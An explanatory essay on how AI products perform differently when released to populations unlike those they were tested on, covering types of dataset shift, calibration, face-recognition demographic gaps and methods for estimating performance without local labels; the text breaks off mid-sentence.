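# When an AI product tested on one population is released to another

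## What changes when an AI product meets a new group of users

An AI product can work well for the people its makers tested it on and badly for others. According to its maker, one skin-diagnosis app included the right condition in its top five guesses for 69.9 percent of images. When Kamulegeya, Bwanika and colleagues tested the app on images from Ugandan patients, it did so for only 17 percent (*Using artificial intelligence on dermatology conditions in Uganda*, 2023). The people whose data went into building and testing a product are its source population. The people a company then wants to release it to are the target population, and they may differ from the source population in country, language, culture, age or health. The performance gap is the difference between the product's measured performance in the two populations, which is about 53 percentage points for this app.

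That figure is rough, because the Ugandan test had only 123 images and its reference diagnoses came from general practitioners rather than dermatologists. But the case is a useful starting point because so much changed at once. All the Ugandan patients had the darkest skin type on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, while an estimated 5 to 10 percent of the 63,237 training images showed black skin. The diseases also differed. Fungal infections were the largest group in the Ugandan test, with 33 of the 123 images, and the app recognised none of them. Kamulegeya and colleagues suspect that the training data held too few, since such infections are less common in Western countries. Fungal infections don't explain the whole drop, because the app still scored only 21 out of 90, or 23 percent, without them.

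### Three kinds of shift

Statisticians sort such changes by what differs between the populations and what stays put.

In covariate shift, the inputs differ, but the same input still has the same right answer. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives the example of a model that is trained on younger patients and then used on older ones. A model that had learned the right answers perfectly would carry over unchanged, as *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) points out. Real models learn them only approximately, and the approximation is worst where the training data were sparse. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) describes this effect in credit scoring. New applicants fall in a region that the training data barely covered, so predictions get worse even though the relationship between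 an applicant's details and default hasn't changed.

Label shift occurs when an outcome is more or less common in the target population than in the original one, but people with the same outcome look alike in both. For example, two hospitals may see the same disease with the same symptoms, but one may see it five times as often. Outcome rates can differ widely even between countries with good health care. Li (2026) reports rates of 10.4 percent in Sweden, 16.3 percent in Singapore and 21.9 percent in Chile for a combined measure of adverse pregnancy outcomes. Those rates alone do not establish a pure label shift, since the affected women may also look different between countries.

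Concept shift is a change in the right answer, or in the chance of the outcome, for the same input. Chinese bus lanes caused this problem for Tesla. Hetzner (2025) reported in *Elon Musk’s dream of Tesla robotaxis has been stymied in China* that Musk told investors cars there may use a bus lane only at certain hours, and that a mistake brings an automatic ticket. A manoeuvre that is correct in one country can therefore be an offence in another. After Tesla released the software to Chinese owners in early 2025, one driver collected seven tickets in a single drive because the car used bike lanes and made illegal manoeuvres, according to Electrek. Tesla also had trouble getting data to teach the system the local rules, because China would not let the training video leave the country and the US government would not allow training inside China. The company used street videos from the internet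 instead. By the time of the Chinese launch in May 2026, it had set up a data centre and training in China, the South China Morning Post reported.

Right answers can also differ because people judge differently. For *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023), Lee, Jung and colleagues had people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States label the same 1,580 English posts as hateful or not, with five annotators per country and a majority vote. All five countries agreed on only 56.2 percent of the posts. Australia and Britain agreed most often, on 83.7 percent, and Singapore and South Africa least often, on 74 percent. A filter that exactly matched Singapore's labels would therefore be wrong on about a quarter of the posts by South African standards. Any two panels of five would disagree somewhat, so Lee and colleagues also drew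 random panels from the pooled annotators. Panels from two different countries agreed less, on average, than the random panels did.

The same distinctions can be written in probability notation. X is the input (a photograph, a recording, a patient's record) and Y is the right answer or the outcome. P(X) is how often each kind of input turns up, and P(Y) is how common each outcome is. P(Y|X) is the chance of an outcome given a particular input, which a predictive model is built to estimate. P(X|Y) is how often each kind of input turns up among cases with a given outcome. The table follows the scheme in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023).

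| Shift | P(X) | P(Y) | P(X\|Y) | P(Y\|X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | changes | may change | changes | same |
| Label | usually changes | changes | same | changes |
| Concept | may stay the same | may change | changes | changes |

The last column is easy to misread because P(Y|X) changes under label shift as well as concept shift. For example, a fever points to malaria more often where malaria is common. Under label shift, the new base rate explains the entire change, so anyone who knows that rate can correct for it, which is not possible under concept shift. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) uses similar reasoning to rank the shifts by difficulty. Developers can often correct part of a covariate or label shift because part of the old relationship still holds, but not under concept shift.

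The type of shift also depends on what the system receives as input. A driving system that received the country and time of day along with the camera image could in principle learn both sets of bus-lane rules. Moving it to China would then be a covariate shift, because it would receive inputs it had rarely received before.

Moving a product to a new population usually involves more than one kind of shift. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, which describes a design for a bedside monitoring system, lists what could go wrong when a model built on records from one Boston hospital is used at another site. Patients at a specialist heart centre may have higher readings on a blood test for heart strain (covariate shift). The share of patients who deteriorate may differ from Boston's (label shift). If doctors at the new hospital step in earlier, fewer patients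 in the same condition will deteriorate (concept shift). These are typical concerns, though the paper does not measure them.

### Changes in measurement

Sometimes the people are much the same, but the data recorded from them differs. Castro and colleagues treat a scan as an imperfect measurement of the patient's anatomy, so a new scanner changes the image even when the anatomy is the same. Similarly, the same word sounds different in another accent, and two hospitals may file the same blood test under different codes. Dim lighting in Thai clinics also affected Google's eye-screening system.

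*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) recounts a study of a model for detecting hip fractures. The model scored 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect separation of fractures from non-fractures. When the researchers compared fracture patients only with non-fracture patients who resembled them in age, sex, weight, recent falls and pain, the score fell to 0.67. When they also matched on hospital details such as the scanner's make and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52. Much of the model's performance apparently came from these patient and hospital details, which differ from one hospital to another.

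Van Calster and colleagues point out that a model can get worse when staff at the new site measure its inputs more carefully than staff did at the old one, because the model was fitted to the cruder readings. They also cite a study of 2,407 women with ovarian tumours in which the recorded use of hormonal therapy ranged from about 0 to 20 percent depending on which clinician filled in the form. A later survey found that the clinicians with high rates had asked more thoroughly, and that clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy.

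### When only the mix changes

A gap can appear even though the product performs exactly as before for every kind of person. Suppose that a model errs on 3 percent of cases in group A and 20 percent in group B. The overall error rate is each group's rate multiplied by its share of the population:

- With 95 percent A and 5 percent B, it is 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 20 = 3.85 percent.
- With 10 percent A and 90 percent B, it is 0.10 × 3 + 0.90 × 20 = 18.3 percent.

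Nothing about the model has changed between those two lines.

A performance gap between populations can come from unequal performance within one of them. Group B already got bad results in the source population, but the average error rate of 3.85 percent hid them. The gap appears when the company releases the product somewhere with many more people like B. Reporting each group's results separately would have given a warning, though a weaker one than it might seem, because a test on 1,000 people from the source population includes only about 50 from group B. Ten errors among 50 people are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from roughly 11 to 33 percent.

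The calculation is also valid only if people in group B are alike in the source and target populations. If they differ in language or in severity of disease, the 20 percent will not apply to the target population either.

### Alarms and cut-offs

Many AI products produce a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which the score triggers an alarm. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who trigger the alarm, and specificity is the share of people without it who don't. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity but lowers specificity.

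A test with 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity, used on 1,000 people in a clinic where 20 percent have the disease, flags 180 of the 200 sick people and 80 of the 800 healthy ones, so about 69 percent of its alarms are right. In a general screening programme with the same number of people, where 2 percent have the disease, it flags 18 of the 20 sick people and 98 of the 980 healthy ones, so about 16 percent of its alarms are right. This is pure label shift, because only the share of people with the disease has changed. A doctor who learned to trust the alarms in the clinic, and kept trusting them in the screening programme, would be wrong about roughly five out of six.

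In practice, sensitivity and specificity also change. Several companies sell software that scores chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* notes that people who have had the disease before may get falsely high scores, while HIV and old age can affect sensitivity by making an X-ray look atypical. A country with many former patients would then see more false alarms at the same cut-off. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*, which compared twelve of these products in South Africa, reports that the World Health Organization advises against using one cut-off everywhere. One reason, separate from accuracy, is that a low cut-off finds more cases but sends more people for confirmatory tests, and countries differ in how many tests they can afford.

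### Why ranking can survive a move while calibration fails

A model that predicts risks can be judged on two separate qualities, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the model ranks people with the outcome above people without it. It is usually measured by the AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the 0.5-to-1 scale used in the hip-fracture study. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Calibration is how well the predicted risks match what happens. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 percent of the people given a 20 percent risk have the outcome.

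Label shift pulls the two apart, and a little arithmetic shows how. AUC compares scores between people with the outcome and people without it. Label shift alters the sizes of those two groups but not the scores inside them, so AUC stays where it was. The stated risks do go wrong. By Bayes' rule,

odds of the outcome given the input = base-rate odds × how many times more common that input is among people with the outcome than among people without it.

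Only the base-rate odds change. They are 1 to 4 at 20 percent prevalence and 1 to 49 at 2 percent, so every patient's odds shrink by the same factor of about 12, and the ranking of patients by risk stays the same. A patient with a stated risk of 50 percent has an actual risk of about 7.5 percent, and a patient with a stated risk of 90 percent has an actual risk of about 42 percent.

A similar pattern appears in real data. *Development of risk models of incident hypertension using machine learning* applied the American Framingham formula for high blood pressure to 17,852 people in a Norwegian health study. Its AUC was about 0.79, comparable to that of new models built on the Norwegian data, but it overestimated the risks. Simple recalibration, which adjusts the scores using local data without retraining the model, corrected the risks without changing the ranking. In *External validation and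 updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis*, a model for lung inflammation after radiotherapy had an AUC of 0.708 in the group used to build it and 0.718 in an outside group. The true odds in the outside group were only about a third of those predicted. That group had just 100 patients, so the similar AUC is weak evidence on its own.

Poor calibration matters because people use cut-offs to make decisions. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two formulas for the ten-year risk of heart disease, checked on two million British patients. The formulas ranked patients almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for a version of Framingham. QRISK2 was well calibrated and put 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 above the 20 percent risk threshold for treatment. Framingham overestimated the risk and put 206 above it. Choosing the formula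 with the higher AUC would have meant selecting nearly twice as many men for treatment.

A model may rank people by risk less accurately in a new population. *Early individualized risk prediction using clinical data for children* describes models for severe dengue that researchers trained in Vietnam and tested in Thailand. In Thailand, AUC was on average 11 percent lower for one outcome and 17 percent lower for another, and the predicted risks were also miscalibrated. Covariate shift and concept shift can both make the ranking less accurate. AUC can also fall because the new patients are more alike, which makes them harder to rank. Across 104 heart-disease models, median AUC fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in outside data, and Van Calster and colleagues attribute about a third of that fall to this similarity.

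### Drift over time

The same population also changes over time. EuroSCORE, a formula that estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, predicted an average risk of 5.6 percent for British and Irish patients in 2001, when 4.1 percent died. By 2011 it predicted 7.6 percent and 2.8 percent died, yet its AUC showed no systematic decline. The same pattern appears when a model moves to a new place, and both changes can happen at once. *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* tested a lung-disease model on newer records from two English regions. Average predictions were about right in the North East and too low in London, with AUCs near 0.8 in both.

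In practice, however, a company whose product drifts keeps receiving results from its existing users, while a company about to release a product to a new population has no results from users there.

### Five views on what justifies a release

Kamulegeya and colleagues take the broad-data view that a product whose training data include enough kinds of people will work for all of them. Supporters of estimation think that a developer can calculate performance in the target population before release without knowing the correct answers for that population, for instance by reweighting, which counts source cases more or less heavily until their mix matches the target's. Supporters of the bounds view seek only a proven limit on how large the error could be, and *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) derives one that covers both shifts in its title. Because performance varies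 from place to place, Van Calster and colleagues recommend local testing, with a validation study in each location before anyone uses the model there. Advocates of staged release would begin with a pilot limited to some users or regions and extend it only as the results hold up.

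## The view that broad data makes one product fit all

Supporters of broad data see sparse training data as the main cause of performance gaps. They say the skin-diagnosis app failed in Uganda because its makers had collected too few pictures of black skin and of fungal infections. A developer can prevent such failures, they argue, by collecting data from every group, testing each group separately and improving the product until it also works well for the worst-served group. The developer can then release one product everywhere.

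The approach has practical advantages. Most of the work happens before release, so the developer doesn't have to learn about a failure from the people it harms. A clinic in a small country doesn't need the money or staff to run its own study, and it gets each later improvement at the same time as a large hospital elsewhere.

A mathematical argument also supports this view. A model's overall error rate is an average of its error rates in each group, weighted by group size, so it can't be higher than the highest of them. The model in the earlier example, with error rates of 3 percent in group A and 20 percent in group B, therefore can't do worse than 20 percent in any mix of the two. If its developer cut the error rate in B to 5 percent, the overall rate would be at most 5 percent in any mix, and the developer wouldn't need to know the mix in the target country. The argument holds only if everyone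 in the target population belongs to a group that the developer tested and, as before, each group is alike in both populations.

### Collecting, testing and training by group

In stratified data collection, the developer decides in advance how many people to recruit from each group. A sample of 1,000 people could include 500 from group B instead of about 50. The plain average over such a sample doesn't describe the source population, so the developer has to weight each group's result by its share of that population to get the overall figure.

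The number of people needed depends on the size of the gap that the test should detect. For two groups with error rates p₁ and p₂, the standard formula is

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a gap where there is none to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap. For error rates of 5 and 10 percent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 people in each group. A company that relied on random sampling would have to test about 8,600 people to get 430 from a group that makes up 5 percent of the population. Detecting a smaller gap, such as 5 percent versus 6 percent, takes far more people, about 8,150 in each group.

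The developer then reports the worst group's result alongside the average, and can also train the model to improve it. Ordinary training looks for the model settings θ that minimise the average loss, where loss is a penalty for wrong answers:

minimise over θ: p₁L₁(θ) + p₂L₂(θ) + …

Here L₁ is the average loss in group 1 and p₁ is that group's share of the training data. A group with a 5 percent share has little influence on the sum. Group distributionally robust optimisation replaces the sum with its worst member:

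minimise over θ: max over groups g of L_g(θ)

The training program keeps a weight for each group. After each batch of examples, it multiplies each group's weight by exp(ηL_g), where L_g is the group's loss and η is a small constant, so the weights of the groups with the highest losses grow the most. It then rescales the weights to add up to one and adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss.

The two objectives can favour different models. Suppose a second model errs on 5 percent of cases in A and 8 percent in B. In a source population with 95 percent A, its overall error rate is 5.15 percent, compared with 3.85 percent for the first model, so a developer who looked only at the average would keep the first. But the second model has a much lower error rate in the worst group, 8 percent instead of 20. In a target population with 90 percent B, the second model would err on 7.7 percent of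 cases and the first on 18.3 percent. The drawback is that the second model makes two more errors per hundred cases in group A.

Robust training can't make up for having too few people from a group in the training data. A large neural network can memorise a few hundred examples, and its training loss then falls close to zero in every group, even if it still does badly on new people from the smallest one. After that, training that focuses on the group with the highest loss has almost nothing left to correct. The developer can restrict how closely the network fits its training data, but collecting more data from the small group is a more direct remedy.

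### Gender Shades and the re-audit

The best-known evidence for this view comes from software that labels a face as male or female. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. They found that 79.6 and 86.2 percent of the people in two existing sets of test photographs had lighter skin, so they built a new set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries partly for their high share of women in parliament. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type. The error rates, in percent, were as follows.

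| Product | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

A customer who saw only the first column would not have known about the second. Separate results for women and for darker-skinned people would still have understated the error rate for darker-skinned women. Face++ erred on 21.3 percent of women and 16.5 percent of darker faces, but on 34.5 percent of darker women. It did slightly better on darker men than on lighter men, so dark skin alone can't explain its errors.

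Photo quality was another possible explanation, because the European portraits tended to be sharper. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the 437 South African portraits, which were consistent in quality and included both skin groups. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8 percent of the darker women in that set and nobody else. Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that darker skin was correlated with facial shapes or styles of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. That is plausible, but they could not confirm it because none of the companies said what data they had used.

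Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap in error rates between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank from 20.8 to 1.5 points at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Accuracy for lighter-skinned men did not fall, and overall error fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 percent for darker-skinned women.

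For supporters of broad data, this is close to an ideal result, because someone measured a neglected group and companies then largely fixed the problem without making the product worse for others. But the re-audit used the same portraits as the original, so it can't show how far the improvement extended to other faces. Amazon and Kairos are a weak comparison group because nobody had tested them in 2017. The companies' statements stressed better training data, but outsiders couldn't check how much of the gain came from data rather than other changes.

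IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women in its own version of the test, while the re-audit found 17 percent. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software had at least 99 percent confidence. The company later built a more diverse set of faces from photographs on Flickr, whose users had not agreed to appear in a face recognition data set and might have refused if asked.

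### From labelling faces to recognising them

Face recognition software turns each photograph into a list of numbers, compares two lists and produces a similarity score. If the score is above a cut-off, the system treats the two photographs as showing the same person. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of one person. Most systems use the same cut-off for everyone, so if an algorithm gives strangers in one group higher similarity scores than strangers in another, the first group will have more false positives.

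The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measured these differences in 189 algorithms from 99 developers (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*). It used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people from US police bookings, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 and sometimes by more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In the high-quality application photographs, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common among Eastern Europeans. They were also two to five times as common in women as in men.

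Some algorithms developed in China reversed part of this pattern. They had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, in some cases lower than on white faces. O'Toole had earlier reported a similar result in *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms*, which combined eight Western algorithms into one and five East Asian algorithms into another. At strict cut-offs, each combination was more accurate on faces from its own region.

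This is good evidence that East Asian faces are not inherently harder for software to tell apart. The most likely explanation is that Chinese developers trained on more Chinese faces. Grother and colleagues treat the developer's location as a stand-in for the training data, but they did not see that data or try to establish causes. The Chinese results also support the idea of one product for everyone less than they seem to, since every other view would predict that an algorithm works well in its home region. Better support comes from a handful of algorithms for searching large databases, from developers including Idemia and NEC, that had no detectable differences in false positives between groups. One of NEC's algorithms was also, by many measures, the most accurate that NIST had tested.

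### Face recognition in 2025 and 2026

Face recognition has become extremely accurate at finding the right person. In *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) describes a test in which ten algorithms searched for his 2004 portrait among those of 12 million other people. The portrait was the top match even when the search photograph was taken ten years later and showed him in full profile. He says a recent leading algorithm will always succeed if the person is in the database and the photographs are recent and good enough, with a few caveats, including demographics.

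The remaining differences are mostly in false positives. Grother reports that, for one algorithm at a fixed cut-off, two men aged 20 to 35 have about a 1 in 24,000 chance of a false match if both were born in Poland and about a 1 in 1,550 chance if both were born in Ghana.

Rates this low still matter in a search, because the software compares one photograph with everyone in the database. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last updated in December 2025, gives the example of a database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. If two different women falsely match once in 100,000 comparisons, about 18 percent of searches for a woman who isn't in the database will return someone else. If the rate for men is one in 10 million, this will happen in fewer than 1 percent of searches for a man who isn't in the database.

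The same document shows how much the choice of algorithm matters. In NIST's test searches, one algorithm's false positive rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, while another's rates stayed within a factor of three. Part of the larger difference arose because the database held 94,115 East Asian women and only 27,994 Eastern European women, but adjusting for group size still leaves a factor of about 60.

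NIST says such differences arise because developers don't train on diverse enough data and don't train their algorithms to equalise false positive rates. The first reason fits the broad-data view, but the second suggests that diverse data may not be enough unless training also rewards equal results. NIST advises operators to set the cut-off based on the group with the most false positives, which protects that group but causes more missed matches for everyone.

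Some developers have reduced the differences since 2019, according to NIST, but the industry as a whole has not eliminated them. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, September 2026) reports that they remained in the latest results for comparing two photographs. In facial age estimation, a separate task, the differences are shrinking among the newest algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. In Britain, the police inspectorate found in November 2026 that the algorithm police use to search stored photographs was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities (Bot Mutiny, *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests*, 2026).

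There is evidence that developers can build one product with small gaps between groups, but not that they will. One reason they may not, Grother and colleagues suggested in 2019, is that developers who entered NIST's tests mainly wanted to lower their overall false negative rate. Lowering that rate does little for a group whose problem is false positives.

### Accuracy on the line

Supporters of broad data can also cite *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), which compared many image models on data like their training data and on data that differed from it. The tasks included recognising everyday objects, classifying satellite images and identifying animals in photographs from wildlife cameras. Models that were more accurate on the familiar data were also more accurate on the unfamiliar data, and they fell close to a line on a graph of one accuracy against the other.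 This held across different model designs, training times and amounts of training data.

If the same is true of a product for people, a test on the source population shows which of several models to release, even in a country where the company has no data, but not how well that model will work there. Suppose one model is 90 percent accurate in the source population and 75 percent in the target population, and a better one is 95 percent and 82 percent accurate. The company should release the better one, but that only shrinks the performance gap from 15 points to 13. Both models are on the line, which is well below the diagonal where the two accuracies would be equal. The company can't tell how far below without testing at least a few models on labelled data from the target population.

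More data of the same kind moves a model up the line. This improves accuracy for both populations, but the model stays about as far below the diagonal as other models with the same source accuracy. A developer would probably need a different kind of data to get a model above the line. A company that doubles its data by recruiting more of its existing users is therefore not following the broad-data approach.

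Miller and colleagues found exceptions to this pattern, with weaker correlations for some artificially distorted photographs and for a set of tissue images from several hospitals. The tissue result weakens the case for applying the pattern to medicine, particularly as none of the cases that fit the pattern involved patients.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that the correlation can even turn negative, so that models that are more accurate in the source population tend to be less accurate elsewhere. This can happen when some training labels are wrong and the data contain many features irrelevant to the right answer. A model can fit the wrong labels by relying on those features, which may barely reduce its accuracy on familiar data but causes errors once the features change. Shortcuts can have the same effect. A model that relied even more than the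 hip-fracture model on details such as the scanner's make could have been more accurate at the original hospital and less accurate at the next one.

### Too many groups

Critics object that a developer would have to cover an endless number of groups. Gender Shades showed that testing women and darker-skinned people separately isn't enough, and the same reasoning applies to every further trait. Two sexes, six skin types, five age bands and twenty countries make 1,200 combinations. Detecting a difference between error rates of 5 and 10 percent takes 430 people per group, so the developer would need 516,000 people.

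The developer also can't safely ignore small combinations of traits. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* tracks 50 combinations of sex, age band and region of birth, at cut-offs that give an overall false match rate of about 1 in 33,000. NIST reports that one algorithm at that setting falsely matched different Nigerian women over 65 in about 1 in 72 comparisons.

Supporters reply that a developer doesn't need a large sample for every combination. Groups share features, so photographs of older Ghanaian women should make a model more accurate on older Nigerian women, and a statistical model can combine results from neighbouring groups to estimate the error rate in a small one. The developer can then spend the remaining budget where the estimates look worst or where a mistake would do the most harm. The search algorithms that showed no detectable differences between groups also suggest that a general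 improvement can help many groups.

This is a good reply for face recognition, because the relevant groups are fairly easy to name and whether two photographs show the same person does not depend on the country. It is weaker when nobody thought to record the trait that matters. A developer who had balanced the skin-diagnosis app's data perfectly by skin type, sex and age, for example, could still have left out fungal infections. When people in different countries disagree about the right answer, as they did about hateful posts, broader data gives the model contradictory examples unless the model also receives the country as an input.

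## The view that performance can be estimated before release without local labels

The right answers, called labels, are usually the expensive part of a test. A company that wants to take a skin-diagnosis app to a new country can collect 5,000 photographs from clinics there fairly quickly, but it can't count the app's errors until dermatologists have diagnosed the patients. Sometimes the labels don't exist yet. A lender waits months to learn who defaulted, as Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues note in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026). Supporters of estimation want to forecast performance without waiting for local labels, so they combine labeled cases from the source population, unlabeled cases from the target population, and an assumption about what stays the same between the two.

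Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that even perfect knowledge of the source population and of the target population's inputs isn't enough to work out an arbitrary model's accuracy in the target population. That also requires an assumption that determines P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the input, in the target population. So no single method can work for every kind of shift, and a forecast deserves only as much trust as its assumption.

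### Reweighting

Reweighting assumes covariate shift, in which the same input keeps the same right answer. Shimodaira proposed the standard weight in 2000:

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

Here p(x) is how common input x is in the source population and q(x) is how common it is in the target population. Shimodaira used the weights for training, but they also work for testing. The developer counts each source test case w(x) times and uses the weighted share of correct answers as the forecast.

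Suppose a product is tested on a source population that is 80 percent young and 20 percent old. It is right for 95 percent of the young and 80 percent of the old, or 92 percent overall. The target population is 30 percent young and 70 percent old, so each young test case gets a weight of 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375 and each old one gets 0.70 / 0.20 = 3.5. The forecast accuracy for the target population is 0.30 × 95 + 0.70 × 80 = 84.5 percent.

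The cost is precision, because a few old people now count for a lot. The effective sample size measures the loss:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

A test on 1,000 people from this source population includes 800 young people and 200 old ones, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / (800 × 0.375² + 200 × 3.5²), or about 390. The forecast is roughly as precise as a direct test on 390 people from the target population, with a margin of error of about 3.6 points instead of the 2.2 that 1,000 people would give. If only 1 percent of the source population were old, the effective sample size would be about 20. If none were old, the formula would divide by zero and the method would not work.

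Real populations differ in more than age. When each record has dozens of fields, developers often train a second model to tell source records from target records. If it is trained on equal numbers of both and gives a source record a 20 percent chance of being from the source, that record's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. If the second model separates the two populations almost perfectly, they barely overlap, and nearly all the weight falls on a few unusual source records.

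A broken assumption, unlike poor overlap, may not show up in the weights. Suppose the product is right for only 65 percent of old people in the target population, perhaps because many of them have an illness that the records don't mention. The true accuracy is then 0.30 × 95 + 0.70 × 65 = 74 percent, but the forecast is still 84.5 percent. A much larger source test would narrow the forecast's margin of error without correcting the forecast.

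Reweighting can also be worse than doing nothing when the change lies in how the data are recorded. Leest and colleagues showed this with a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service. They simulated a drop in listening, a software fault that recorded zero activity for half the users, and both together. They then used reweighting and optimal transport to estimate the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of leavers the model identifies with the share of its predicted leavers who do leave. Optimal transport pairs new records with old labelled ones and keeps the old labels, on the assumption that only the recording has changed. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

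| What changed | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records lost activity | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Reweighting failed in the second row because it gave extra weight to inactive subscribers, who often leave, although many of the users with zeros in their records were still listening. The same problem could arise if two hospitals file the same blood test under different codes. The developer can't tell from the shifted data alone which kind of change has happened, and so has to investigate how each site produces its records. Leest and colleagues recommend reproducing any known recording faults in the labelled data as well as reweighting for changes in the people. In their experiments this generally gave better estimates, though they had introduced the faults themselves and so knew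 what to look for.

### Recovering the base rate from the share of alarms

Under label shift, the developer needs to know how common the outcome is in the target population. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, showed how to recover this from the model's own output. If people with the same outcome look alike in both populations, the model's true positive rate (its sensitivity) and its false positive rate carry over, and only the number of people in each group changes:

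share flagged = true positive rate × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

The developer measures the two rates on labelled source data, counts the alarms in the target population and solves for the prevalence:

prevalence = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

If a test has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1, and it flags 26 percent of patients, the prevalence is (0.26 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 20 percent. Without diagnosing anyone in the target population, the developer can forecast that about 69 percent of the alarms will be right, as in the earlier clinic example. The developer can also correct each patient's predicted risk with the odds formula given earlier.

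With more than two possible answers, the two rates become a table of how often the model gives each answer for each true condition. Lipton and colleagues solve the resulting set of linear equations. The model must respond differently to each condition, but it doesn't have to be accurate or well calibrated. Every condition in the target population must also occur in the source data, which would be a problem for a skin app whose source data contained no fungal infections.

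A weak model also makes the estimated prevalence more sensitive to errors in the share flagged. In the example, an error of one percentage point in that share changes the estimate by 1.25 points. For a model with a true positive rate of 0.55 and a false positive rate of 0.45, the same error changes it by 10 points.

Another common method uses the source prevalence to calculate each target patient's risk, averages those risks to get a new prevalence, and repeats the process with that prevalence until the estimate stops changing. Earlier comparisons found this method the most accurate, according to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), but it needs well-calibrated initial risks. The paper proposes an alternative with a weaker calibration requirement.

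Both methods give wrong estimates if sick or healthy people look different in the target population. Former tuberculosis patients, for instance, may get falsely high scores from chest X-ray software. If a country has so many of them that the false positive rate is really 0.2, and the true prevalence is 20 percent, the software will flag 34 percent of people and the formula will overestimate the prevalence at 30 percent.

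To check for label shift, Lipton and colleagues suggest reweighting the source cases to match the estimated prevalence and testing whether their inputs resemble the target inputs. A clear mismatch is good evidence against label shift, but a match doesn't prove it. Suppose the product in the example flags everyone whose X-ray shows a certain shadow, and the X-rays contain no other useful information. In the source population 10 percent of people have the disease, and the product flags 18 percent, half of whom are sick. In the target population it flags 26 percent. Under label shift, the prevalence has doubled to 20 percent and the product errs on 10 percent of people. Under covariate shift, half of the flagged people are still sick, the prevalence is about 14 percent and the product errs on about 14 percent of people. The X-rays are identical in the two scenarios, so no method can be right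 about both, as Garg and colleagues show with a similar example.

A developer therefore needs outside knowledge to choose which assumption to make. Label shift is a reasonable starting assumption when a disease causes the symptoms that the model receives as input, as Lipton and colleagues argue. Their experiments used pictures of digits and everyday objects, and they changed the mix of classes themselves. The results show that the method works when the assumption is true, but a company entering a new country also needs to know whether it is true there.

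### Forecasts from confidence

Most classifiers attach a probability to each answer, so the simplest forecast of accuracy is the average of these probabilities. It is usually too high because neural networks tend to be overconfident. Garg and colleagues proposed a correction called Average Thresholded Confidence:

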